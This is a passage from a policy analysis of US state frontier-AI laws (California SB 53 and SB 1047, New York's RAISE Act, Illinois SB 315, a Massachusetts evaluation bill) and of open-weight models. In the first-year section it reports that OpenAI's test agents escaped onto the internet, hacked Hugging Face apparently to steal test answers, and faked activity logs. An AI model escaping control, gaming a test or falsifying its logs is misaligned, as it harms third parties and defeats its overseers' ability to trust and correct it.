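Anthropic's statement also gives some reason to doubt that the company was responsible for all the September cuts. Anthropic wanted developers to disclose more about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules, but the amendments had just simplified the disclosures and removed the attorney general's power to update the law's scope.

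### A first step, or existing practice?

Supporters and critics largely agree that SB 53 wrote existing voluntary practices into law, but they disagree about how much that achieved. Anthropic said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, and Senator Scott Wiener's office said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments."

The supporters' best argument is that regulators didn't yet know enough to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a dilemma in which early rules may entrench the wrong precautions, while waiting leaves the public exposed. Disclosure produces evidence for later laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favors free markets, also calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point." *Trust but Verify* has close ties to both the law and the industry.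 Cuéllar, one of its writers, helped lead the working group and has since joined Anthropic, and one of the paper's advisers now works at OpenAI.

Writing a voluntary practice into law can still change a company's behavior, because the company can no longer quietly abandon the practice. SB 53 offers only limited protection against this, since a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In July 2026, KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

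Critics also object to the whistleblower rules. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that the late amendments left too few people eligible. SB 53's protections do not cover an outside tester, or an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety. The engineer may still have some protection when reporting that a large developer ignored its own framework, because SB 53 makes that illegal and California's general whistleblower law covers reports of illegal conduct.

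### The first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The first public accusation came in February, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

A more specific dispute followed in September. In its framework, published in May, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the reports on the models OpenAI had released since. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, alleged at least three violations that year. OpenAI again said it had complied and pointed to its separate Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says it does not assess the risk of losing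 control. Without SB 53, omitting the tiers would only have broken a promise, though OpenAI could also have avoided the problem by promising less.

The law's incident reporting failed to cover a much bigger incident that summer. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to steal the test's answers. About 700 agents took part. In August, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

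The hack had not injured anyone or caused a catastrophe, so most of the law's categories clearly did not apply. KQED reported that the law also excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the law exempts a model that deceives its developers to get around their controls only if the evaluation was designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and Mission Local reports that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The state could therefore have argued that OpenAI had to report the deception, but it would also have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

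Wiener now says that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's audits might have exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's testing, but they would have checked the company against its own protocol, and nobody knows what that protocol would have required. Newsom's spokesperson answered critics of the veto by pointing out that the governor had signed SB 53, which was "designed to be updated."

On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the hack, but under laws older than SB 53. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents, but publicly disclosed only 27. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but Xinhua mentions no claim under it. The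 state may have preferred the older laws because they let it seek restitution and court orders as well as penalties.

OpenAI has since called for a stronger SB 53. Around the start of December, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to tighten California's rules and set "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so if the bill passes, his successor will decide whether to sign it.

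## Why were outside audits dropped in New York but kept in Illinois?

Senator Wiener gave up audits in SB 53 to get a bill that California's governor would sign. New York's legislators had removed an audit requirement from the RAISE Act three months earlier, and Illinois enacted one the following summer with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' support may not explain the difference, because Illinois also acted a year after New York's legislature, had a more willing governor, and could copy two other states' laws. Massachusetts may offer a better test of the companies' influence, because OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about a stricter duty there.

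### How a compliance audit works

Illinois is the first US state to make AI developers hire auditors, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's text requires an outside auditor to check every year whether a large developer has complied with Section 10 of the law. That section covers the developer's safety framework, its reports on new models and the truthfulness of its public statements about catastrophic risk.

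The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the results. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again next year has some reason to be lenient.

The developer must give the auditor everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of its published documents. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer can require the auditor to read this material on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor then signs a report describing any material deviations from the law's requirements, the reasons for them and possible improvements. The report must also include an assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in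 charge of compliance have enough authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, and to have two executives review the results before release. If the auditor finds that only one executive reviewed the latest model, the auditor must describe the lapse in the report, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But if the developer ran the promised tests, it would pass the audit even if those tests were too easy to reveal the danger. An independent evaluator would test the model directly and might find it dangerous even though the developer had kept every promise.

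Compliance audits are easier to carry out than evaluations because the auditor has a written standard to check against. But the developer writes most of that standard, and vague promises are harder to break. Illinois's audit also doesn't cover the Section 15 duty to report serious incidents to the state. The auditor must check whether a developer followed its own procedures for handling incidents, but not whether it reported every incident it should have.

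### When New York lost its audit

The RAISE Act originally had a very similar audit requirement. The New York State Senate's first version, from March 2025, would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and the first amended version kept the requirement. The second amended version, which both chambers passed in June, removed it, and the audit requirement never became law.

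Accounts of the law often misstate when legislators removed the audit requirement. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* says that the law Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 required a yearly audit, and that the 2026 amendments removed it. It also says the signed law included whistleblower protections and a rule that a developer must have spent $5 million on a single model. Legislators had removed both of those provisions by June 2025, so the law firm was probably working from an earlier draft.

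The mistake matters because it shifts the blame from legislators to Hochul. Legislators cut the audit about six months before her proposed rewrite became public.

Legislators cut much else in the same revision. Companies still training their first frontier model no longer had to write a safety protocol beforehand, and developers could again use contracts to shift their liability to customers. Legislators also narrowed a developer's responsibility for what other people did with its models. In the earlier drafts, a developer was responsible if it had made a catastrophe substantially easier or more likely. In the version that passed, the developer's actions had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct had to be a foreseeable and probable result of those actions, and the developer had to have been able to prevent it by reasonable means.

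New York's sponsors seem to have dropped the audit requirement as part of a package of concessions, although it is unclear who asked for them. They kept a ban on releasing dangerous models, which would have restricted developers far more than an audit. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, proposed yearly outside verification again in 2026, so he was probably reluctant to drop the original requirement.

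| | RAISE Act, March 2025 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, 2026 rewrite | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Banned | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Maximum penalties (first violation, then later ones) | 5 percent of the cost of training computation, then 15 percent | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
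| Smallest catastrophe covered | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
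| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | No | Yes |

### What the governor's rewrite removed

Hochul used nearly all the time she had to act on the bill. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, it would have died if she had not acted by the end of the year. Because she could kill it without a formal veto, legislators had to accept most of what she wanted or risk getting nothing.

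The most important loss was the release ban. The New York State Senate's June text prohibited large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm." Developers would have judged the risk first, without needing approval, but the attorney general could have challenged their judgment in court. The rewrite (New York State Senate, 2026) requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments. A developer can still release a model it has assessed as dangerous unless its own framework forbids that.

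The rewrite also cut the maximum penalties by 90% and limited them to large developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models still have to publish some information and report incidents, but the act sets no penalty if they don't. The rewrite dropped the June text's provision explicitly allowing the attorney general to seek court orders against violations.

Legislators had insisted on keeping the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but it now applies to far fewer incidents. Under the June text, a developer had to report the theft of a model if it was evidence of an increased risk of catastrophe. Now the developer has to report the theft itself only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

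The rewrite also significantly changed which companies the law covers. A start-up that had spent $300 million on computing to train frontier models but had almost no revenue would have had all the duties in the June text, but the rewrite exempts it from the heaviest ones. Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul's proposal also removed a provision on distillation, the use of one model's output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The provision's supporters had wanted to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek.

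The sponsors won some improvements on California's SB 53, the basis for the rewrite. City & State reported that developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, whereas Hochul's proposal would have required them to describe only how they approached it. Illinois later adopted the weaker wording. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules on reporting and publication. The rewrite lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 people to just over 50, one of the few points on which it is stricter than the June text.

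In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." This was a fair criticism of the release ban, since the June text did not define an unreasonable risk and no court had ever judged one. But legislators could have fixed this by defining the term or telling a state agency to do so. Her objection doesn't explain the lower penalties or the exemption for companies without much revenue.

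### Who lobbied against the RAISE Act?

The bill had well-funded opponents. Lapowsky reported that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025. A super PAC was also attacking Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, who was running for Congress.

Meta and IBM's AI Alliance also campaigned against the RAISE Act. Its members include universities such as Cornell and New York University, so the campaign looked less commercial than one by technology companies alone. But a university can belong to the Alliance without having a view on the bill. In 2026, a center at NYU's business school defended the Illinois audit against the industry's objections.

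Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's draft went further than Tech:NYC, the New York technology industry's lobby group, had asked. They also said the group had told lawmakers it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. The sources were anonymous and seemed to dislike the rewrite, and Tech:NYC declined to comment. If the sources were right, Hochul did more than pass on the local industry's requests. National companies may have asked her for more, since a firm that operates in both New York and California has a reason to want identical laws.

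One source told Lapowsky that the super PAC had probably "scared" Hochul, but described this as a gut reaction. Bores, on the other side, had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for her campaign. Her spokesperson said donations have no effect on government decisions.

A simpler explanation is that California's SB 53 gave Hochul an alternative in December that did not exist in June. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June, SB 53 did not yet contain its disclosure duties, and no state had a comprehensive law on frontier models. By December, California had enacted SB 53 and the largest developers had mostly accepted it, so Hochul could sign a safety law that required little of them beyond what they already had to do. Legislators acknowledged in the rewrite's opening findings that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

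Neither Lapowsky nor City & State names a large developer that fought for the audit or the release ban in New York, which is a difference from Illinois. But even if OpenAI and Anthropic had persuaded New York's legislators to keep the audit in June, it probably would not have lasted, because Hochul's opening offer was nearly identical to a law with no audit requirement.

### OpenAI's first choice in Illinois

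In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was backing a very different Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. Under the bill, a developer whose model caused a catastrophe would not be liable unless it had caused the catastrophe intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined a catastrophe as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to involve a weapon of mass destruction, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify for this protection, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests.

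Suppose a model breaks into hospital computers on its own and does $2 billion of damage. The developer published a protocol and followed it, but carelessly left out a test that would have revealed the problem. Normally the hospitals could sue for negligence, although they might not win. Under SB 3444, they would also have to show that the developer was reckless, which is much harder. Strangely, this protection would not apply if the damage were only $900 million, because that is too little to count as a catastrophe under the bill.

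Ball's proposal, described earlier, also offered developers legal protection in exchange for scrutiny, but private bodies would have had to certify them first. SB 3444 required no outside check. A protocol only had to summarize "whether and how" the developer would use third parties, so a developer that planned to use none could comply by saying so.

A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. OpenAI had told Governor Newsom in 2025 that it planned to sign the EU code, so it might have qualified for the shield with little extra work.

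Some kind of liability shield is defensible. Developers who face unlimited lawsuits however careful they are may withhold useful models, and offering protection under clear conditions gives them a reason to meet those conditions. But SB 3444 required very little in exchange. It also weakened the incentive to go beyond the protocol, since a developer that ignored its own engineers' suggestions for better tests could still be protected.

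Anthropic opposed SB 3444 in April. In 2024, it had wanted courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol after a catastrophe, but that quality would hardly have mattered under the bill. In May, OpenAI withdrew its support for SB 3444 and endorsed SB 315, which required an outside audit and did not shield developers from liability.

### Why did OpenAI change its position?

OpenAI's public explanation was that states could create a national standard by passing similar laws while Congress did nothing. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company calls this "reverse federalism." The Illinois law largely fits this plan. Its definitions and thresholds are nearly identical to those in California and New York, and it prevents cities and counties from adding their own AI rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois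 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The explanation fits OpenAI's earlier behavior. In 2025, the company asked California to avoid duplicating other rules. SB 3444 would have accepted compliance with similar laws in other states and would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. But the explanation doesn't account for the audit requirement, which made Illinois's law less like the other two.

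OpenAI may have accepted the audit because it was cheap. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advised that developers already complying with the other states' laws would need no significant new spending for Illinois for more than a year. The audit, an annual check of OpenAI's own framework, was unlikely to cost much for a company that trains frontier models, and it could not stop a release.

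The dispute over SB 3444 may also have influenced OpenAI's decision to endorse SB 315. Once Anthropic had opposed the bill's liability shield, OpenAI was the large developer asking for protection from lawsuits over mass deaths, a hard position to defend in public. Endorsing SB 315 a few weeks later put OpenAI on the same side as Anthropic, its main critic. The timing is consistent with embarrassment as a motive, but there is no direct evidence for it.

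OpenAI may also have endorsed SB 315 because it expected the bill to pass. A company gains little from opposing a bill that is about to become law, while a supporter can ask for changes and take some credit. In that case, the audit requirement's likely success led to the endorsement, rather than the other way round.

These explanations could all be true. The desire for uniform laws has the most support, because OpenAI kept pursuing them afterward in Massachusetts. But it explains the timing less well, since OpenAI already wanted uniform laws while it still supported the shield.

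### The trade associations' case against the audit

NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress argued that the audit requirement was premature. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, they said there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The center called this argument weak, but it has some basis. Latham & Watkins, which had no obvious reason to take the associations' side, also expected few qualified candidates at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the independence the law requires.

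The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," but these hardly exist yet for frontier model safety, so the first audits could vary widely in quality. A strict auditor might examine thousands of internal documents, while a lenient one might interview a few managers and read the framework.

On the other hand, few firms will train AI auditors until companies have to hire them, so a state that waits for a mature profession could wait indefinitely. Illinois also left time to prepare, since audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The duty to publish a framework starts on the same day, although most large developers already have one because of SB 53.

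The associations' objections had little effect on the votes. Digital Policy Alert reports that the Senate passed the bill on May 21 after adopting four floor amendments. Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026), a software vendor's post, reports final votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, and says Governor Pritzker had already committed to signing.

Pritzker signed the law on July 6, although Latham & Watkins gives the date as July 7. The Daily Herald reported that he said many federal politicians were "captive to special interests" that profit from having no regulation. He presented the law as good for both the industry and the public.

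Illinois legislators also tried to keep later federal rules from displacing the audit. California, New York and Illinois all let developers meet some state duties by complying with equivalent federal rules, but Illinois requires those rules to include independent audits at least as strict as its own. A federal law that required only disclosure would therefore not satisfy Illinois, though Congress could still preempt the state law altogether.

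### Did the split save the Illinois audit?

The split among AI companies was decisive only if the audit requirement would probably have failed had OpenAI and Anthropic sided with the trade associations. At first, the vote margins make that seem unlikely. The Illinois House has 118 members and needs 60 votes to pass a bill, so 51 supporters would have had to change their minds for the bill to fail. In the Senate, which needs 30 votes, 23 supporters would have had to do so.

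But legislators vote on the whole bill, and they could have removed the audit before the vote, as New York's legislators did. Two major developers had said they could accept an audit, which made it harder for the associations to argue that nobody could comply with one. If every developer had called the audit unworkable, the sponsors might have dropped it to protect the rest of the bill.

Still, the audit was already in the bill when legislators amended it in May, and the changes that Anthropic and others requested dealt with who could perform audits and when they would start. This suggests that the sponsors wanted an audit and were negotiating over the details. The evidence would be stronger if the sponsors had committed to an audit before Anthropic took a position, but it is unclear whether they did.

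The other differences between the states are large. In spring 2025, the RAISE Act's sponsors were trying to pass an audit requirement, a release ban and much higher penalties, none of which any state had yet enacted. In 2026, Illinois's legislators could copy most of their bill from laws that the biggest developers were already following or preparing to follow. The audit requirement was the main addition, so the sponsors could concentrate on defending it. Its start date was also much later than New York's would have been, which weakened the best argument against it.

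The governors also differed. Hochul negotiated the RAISE Act down almost to California's level, while Pritzker committed to a bill that went further. Hochul might have tried to remove the audit in Illinois, even with both companies supporting it. New York's release ban might have survived under Pritzker, but the audit would not have, because the legislature had already removed it.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills have failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. The Illinois audit only partly fits this pattern. It goes beyond what the other states require, but it mostly checks whether developers keep promises they wrote themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. That is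 accurate, though the audit does not verify that a model is safe.

OpenAI and Anthropic probably made it easier to pass the Illinois audit requirement but weren't decisive. The timing, the existing laws and the governor seem enough to explain most of the difference from New York. The case for the companies' influence is strongest on the details, particularly the later start.

### Massachusetts and the harder question of evaluations

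Massachusetts legislators are considering the duty that Illinois left out. Section 164 of the state Senate's economic development bill would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every 120 days to assess the catastrophic risks of their models. Developers would face three evaluations a year, compared with one compliance audit in Illinois, and keeping their own promises would not be enough to pass.

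The evaluations would not give the state the power to halt a model. If an evaluator found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer could still sell it. This is nearly the opposite of New York's June 2025 text, which banned the release of dangerous models but did not require outside testing. Evaluations could still matter, because a developer that ignored a clear warning would have trouble defending itself in court or to its customers after an accident.

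Anthropic supports the provision, while OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI wrote to legislators on August 18 and 19 asking them to copy Illinois instead, according to *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), a summary by the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks of The Information's reporting.

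OpenAI's letters help explain why it supported SB 315. Three months after endorsing the Illinois bill, it cited the bill to argue against a stricter one. Bores and Gounardes had faced the same problem in New York, where they considered a law a minimum but the governor preferred to go no further. OpenAI's position is not unreasonable, though, because a developer that had to satisfy a different testing regime in every state could spend a lot on evaluations from which it learned little new, and few people can test frontier models for catastrophic risks.

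Anthropic has less to gain from uniform laws if it expects to pass evaluations more easily than its competitors. It may also think the risks justify the burden. Its support is a larger step than backing SB 315, because in 2024 it argued that developers should decide for themselves how to test their models.

A Massachusetts Senate text, No. 3224, offers legislators a possible compromise. It would require an annual compliance audit, in wording very close to Illinois's. It would also make developers update their own risk reports at least every 180 days and compare each type of risk with its previous level. Adopting only those provisions would give OpenAI most of what it asked for and still let legislators say they had required outside checks.

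Section 164 is a clearer test of how a split among developers affects legislation than Illinois was, because the two developers that supported the Illinois audit are now on opposite sides. If Section 164 became law, Anthropic's support would be a plausible reason, since it would have passed despite opposition from Google and OpenAI. If legislators replaced it with an Illinois-style audit, OpenAI's letters would be the more likely explanation. Section 164 could also fail for reasons unrelated to AI, because it is a small part of a large economic development bill.

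In September, the bill was in a conference committee, where members of the two chambers negotiate a single text in private. If the chambers do not pass an agreed version before the legislative session ends on January 5, 2027, supporters of the evaluations will have to start again with a new bill.

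## What have defenders of open-weight models won?

If an evaluator found a dangerous flaw in ChatGPT or Claude, OpenAI or Anthropic could correct it quickly on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model could correct its own copy, but not the copies other people had downloaded. A law written on the assumption that developers can always fix, restrict or switch off their models may therefore effectively ban open weights, even if no legislator intends it.

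Some companies, investors and academics have campaigned against such rules since 2023. They won clauses in SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act and, in August 2026, an exemption from the White House's review of new models.

### Why can't developers take a model back?

The developer of a closed model can refuse a request, keep a record of it, suspend the user's account or turn the model off. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't do any of these things when they run their own copies, and can't make them install an update.

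In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. The government could not have done the same with a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

Modifying a model also takes far less data than training one, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection showed in its analysis of SB 1047. According to leaked specifications, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI suggested in its guidance that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth as many. The leak may be wrong, and a change in behavior is not the same as the loss of every safeguard, but the gap is so wide that neither point matters much.

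Safety advocates conclude that developers should be most careful before release, since they cannot correct a mistake afterward. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that increasingly capable open models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update their weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). As a precaution, a developer can fine-tune its own model as an attacker would and see how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, and concluded that even the altered version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

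Defenders of open weights accept part of this argument. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with 25 signatories, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that people defending computer systems need models as capable as their attackers'. It also argues that outsiders can find flaws in an open model that they would never see in a closed one.

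Hugging Face tried to use commercial closed models to analyze the logs of an attack by OpenAI's agents, which hacked it in July 2026. The models refused for security reasons, so Hugging Face used open models on its own machines. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so the attack mainly showed that a developer can lose control of a closed model too. For that reason, Axios seems wrong to present the attack as a real-world test of Amodei's argument.

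The two arguments are compatible. Hugging Face needed an open model, and one whose developer had run the safety tests would have worked. Caution matters most when a model can do something dangerous that no downloadable model can do yet. If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding another protects them much less.

### Who defends open weights?

The defenders have different reasons for supporting open-weight models. Meta, which doesn't depend on selling its models, has less to fear from OpenAI or Google if good models are cheap. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator fund start-ups that want to build on models whose owners can't raise the price or cut off access. Hugging Face's business depends on people having models to share. Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, has promoted open-source software for decades. Academics want to study the inner workings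 of models they could never afford to train.

These interests came together against SB 1047. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) lists the bill's critics as including the two investment firms, open-source organizations and the well-known researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. Hugging Face was less hostile. Its researcher Yacine Jernite told Goldman that the bill's aim of making developers more accountable matched the company's positions, but that the bill's drafters had misunderstood who trains large models.

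Many of the independent voices, including Li and the universities in the AI Alliance, had ties to investors or larger companies. LeCun was a professor at New York University and Meta's chief AI scientist. Hugging Face had taken money from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and Mozilla got most of its income from Google.

This makes the number of groups speaking up a poor guide to the breadth of support. The 2026 letter lists Andreessen Horowitz alongside three companies it has funded, Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Replit, and a lobby group it backs, the American Innovators Network. Such ties do not make the arguments insincere, since a researcher who needs model weights would want them no matter who paid for the campaign.

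Nvidia later became the most prominent defender of open-weight models, and it has a clear commercial interest in them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) notes that cheaper models could leave more of the money spent on AI for hardware. Nvidia would probably also prefer many customers to a few, because a giant such as Google can design its own chips, while a hospital or bank that runs an open model will usually buy or rent someone else's. Nvidia also makes open models and, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia expands open AI model portfolio and enlists partners for frontier development* (2026), calls itself the world's largest contributor to open-source AI.

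### What the clauses excused

| Law and subject | Key wording | What it excused | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, shutdown | "All covered model derivatives controlled by a developer" | Shutting down copies that other people had downloaded | The ability to shut down the developer's own copies |
| SB 1047, incident reports | "controlled by the developer" | Reporting incidents that involved other people's copies | Reports on the developer's own copies |
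| SB 1047, fine-tuned models | Cost "exceeds ten million dollars" | All of a developer's duties, for anyone who spent less on fine-tuning | The original developer's duties |
| AI Act, exemption | "free and open-source licence" | Writing technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model | Copyright duties |
| AI Act, limit on the exemption | "shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks" | Nothing | Every duty |

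SB 1047's shutdown clause narrowed over several versions. The spring 2024 version excluded some copies used under a license, but the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusion was too hard to interpret. In June, the Assembly committee limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled. It also clarified that developers could build the shutdown mechanism into their hardware instead of the model, and assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain an "immutable kill switch." Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the limit did not cover the original model, and the final text, State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), extended it to that model.

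Problems with the broader rule explain this change at least as well as lobbying does. No developer could have obeyed that rule after publishing its weights, and the sponsors said they had never meant it to apply so broadly.

The new $10 million threshold for fine-tuned models would have added little at first, because the bill already exempted anyone who used fewer than 3 × 10^25 computing operations for fine-tuning. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million, so the new threshold would have exempted nobody else until the price of computing fell by two-thirds. Still, it gave start-ups a figure in dollars, which is easier to check than a number of operations.

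### Would SB 1047 have ended open-source AI?

Opponents often claimed that the bill would end open-source AI, or at least "stifle" it, as Andreessen Horowitz put it. This was false for the models that existed in 2024, since even the largest were probably far below the bill's computing threshold.

The bill covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations, and a lower threshold of 3 × 10^25 applied only to fine-tuning. Andreessen Horowitz mistakenly compared models' total training computation with the lower threshold when it argued that the bill would soon cover many more models. It counted at least three that already exceeded that threshold, including Meta's Llama 3.1. The firm also wrongly claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The duties fell on developers, and a person became one only by training a covered model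 or by fine-tuning one on a very large scale. A student or a small company could have downloaded a covered model, changed it and shared the result without any duties under the bill.

The worry makes more sense for the company that publishes the weights. The final bill banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and the ban also covered risks from their derivatives. The shutdown clause applied only to copies under the developer's control, but the ban had no such limit.

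thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, concludes that the original developer would have stayed responsible when somebody else fine-tuned its model for less than $10 million. The text is less clear than that. Its definition of a derivative, read literally, leaves out these cheaper versions. But a developer's safety protocol had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. If somebody used a cheaply altered copy in an attack, a court could also have found that the original model had materially enabled it. In practice, thezvi is probably right.

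Suppose two companies train equally capable models that could help someone build a biological weapon, and both add a filter that blocks such requests. The first company keeps its model on its own servers and monitors attempts to get around the filter. The second publishes its weights, and a stranger removes the filter for a few hundred dollars. The first company could argue that the remaining risk was reasonable, but the second would find this very hard. The bill also required courts to consider whether a developer's protocol was worse than those of developers with comparable models. An open-weight developer could not match the first company's monitoring, so it might have looked careless.

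SB 1047 would therefore have left almost all open models unaffected but might have kept the most capable future ones from being open, which safety advocates saw as the purpose of the bill. Meta's lawyers would have had to judge what "unreasonable" meant before each major release, and they might well have advised against publishing. Jernite's objection also applies here, because public bodies, charities and groups of researchers may train large models too, and unlike Meta they often can't switch to selling access if publishing the weights becomes too risky.

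The defenders gained more from Governor Newsom's veto than from any of these clauses, although open source was only one of his concerns.

### The AI Act and the state laws

The European Parliament's June 2023 text applied to foundation models, including those released under open-source licenses. Hugging Face, the software platform GitHub and several nonprofits asked for lighter treatment that summer, and Mistral was lobbying against rules for foundation models in general. The final Act includes the exemption shown in the table. It also exempts open-source developers outside Europe from appointing a representative in the EU.

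The exemption is fairly modest. Developers of open models often publish much of the required documentation anyway, and a model qualifies only if its license lets people use, change and share it freely. Meta's Llama license probably didn't meet this condition, because it made companies with more than 700 million monthly users ask Meta for permission.

More importantly, the exemption ends once a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. Efficient models need less computation, so the exemption does not stop exactly where frontier models start, although *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) says it does. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, of which only 42 billion are active at a time. By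 the usual rule of thumb, which counts only the active parameters, training it would take more than 10^25 operations only if Meta used over 40 trillion tokens. Developers have trained on roughly that much data before, so the model could be on either side of the threshold. Later training by trial and error would add to the total.

The California, New York and Illinois laws have no special rules for open weights. Such rules are hardly necessary, because the laws contain no shutdown rule or release ban, and a developer can publish a safety framework as easily for an open model as for a closed one. By the same rule of thumb, Muse Spark Open would have to be trained on 400 trillion tokens to reach the states' threshold of 10^26 operations, so it may not count as a frontier model under these laws.

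New York's release ban would have been the exception because, like SB 1047, it could have blocked the release of an open model while allowing an equally capable closed one. Open-weight developers therefore had more to gain from its removal than OpenAI or Anthropic did. But Governor Hochul's preference for California's text is enough to explain why the ban was removed.

### How did Washington come to exempt open models?

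Federal policy has favored open weights under two presidents. In July 2024, a Commerce Department agency advised the Biden administration to monitor their risks but not to restrict them yet. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan went further and called on the government to encourage open models, partly so that other countries would build on American technology rather than China's.

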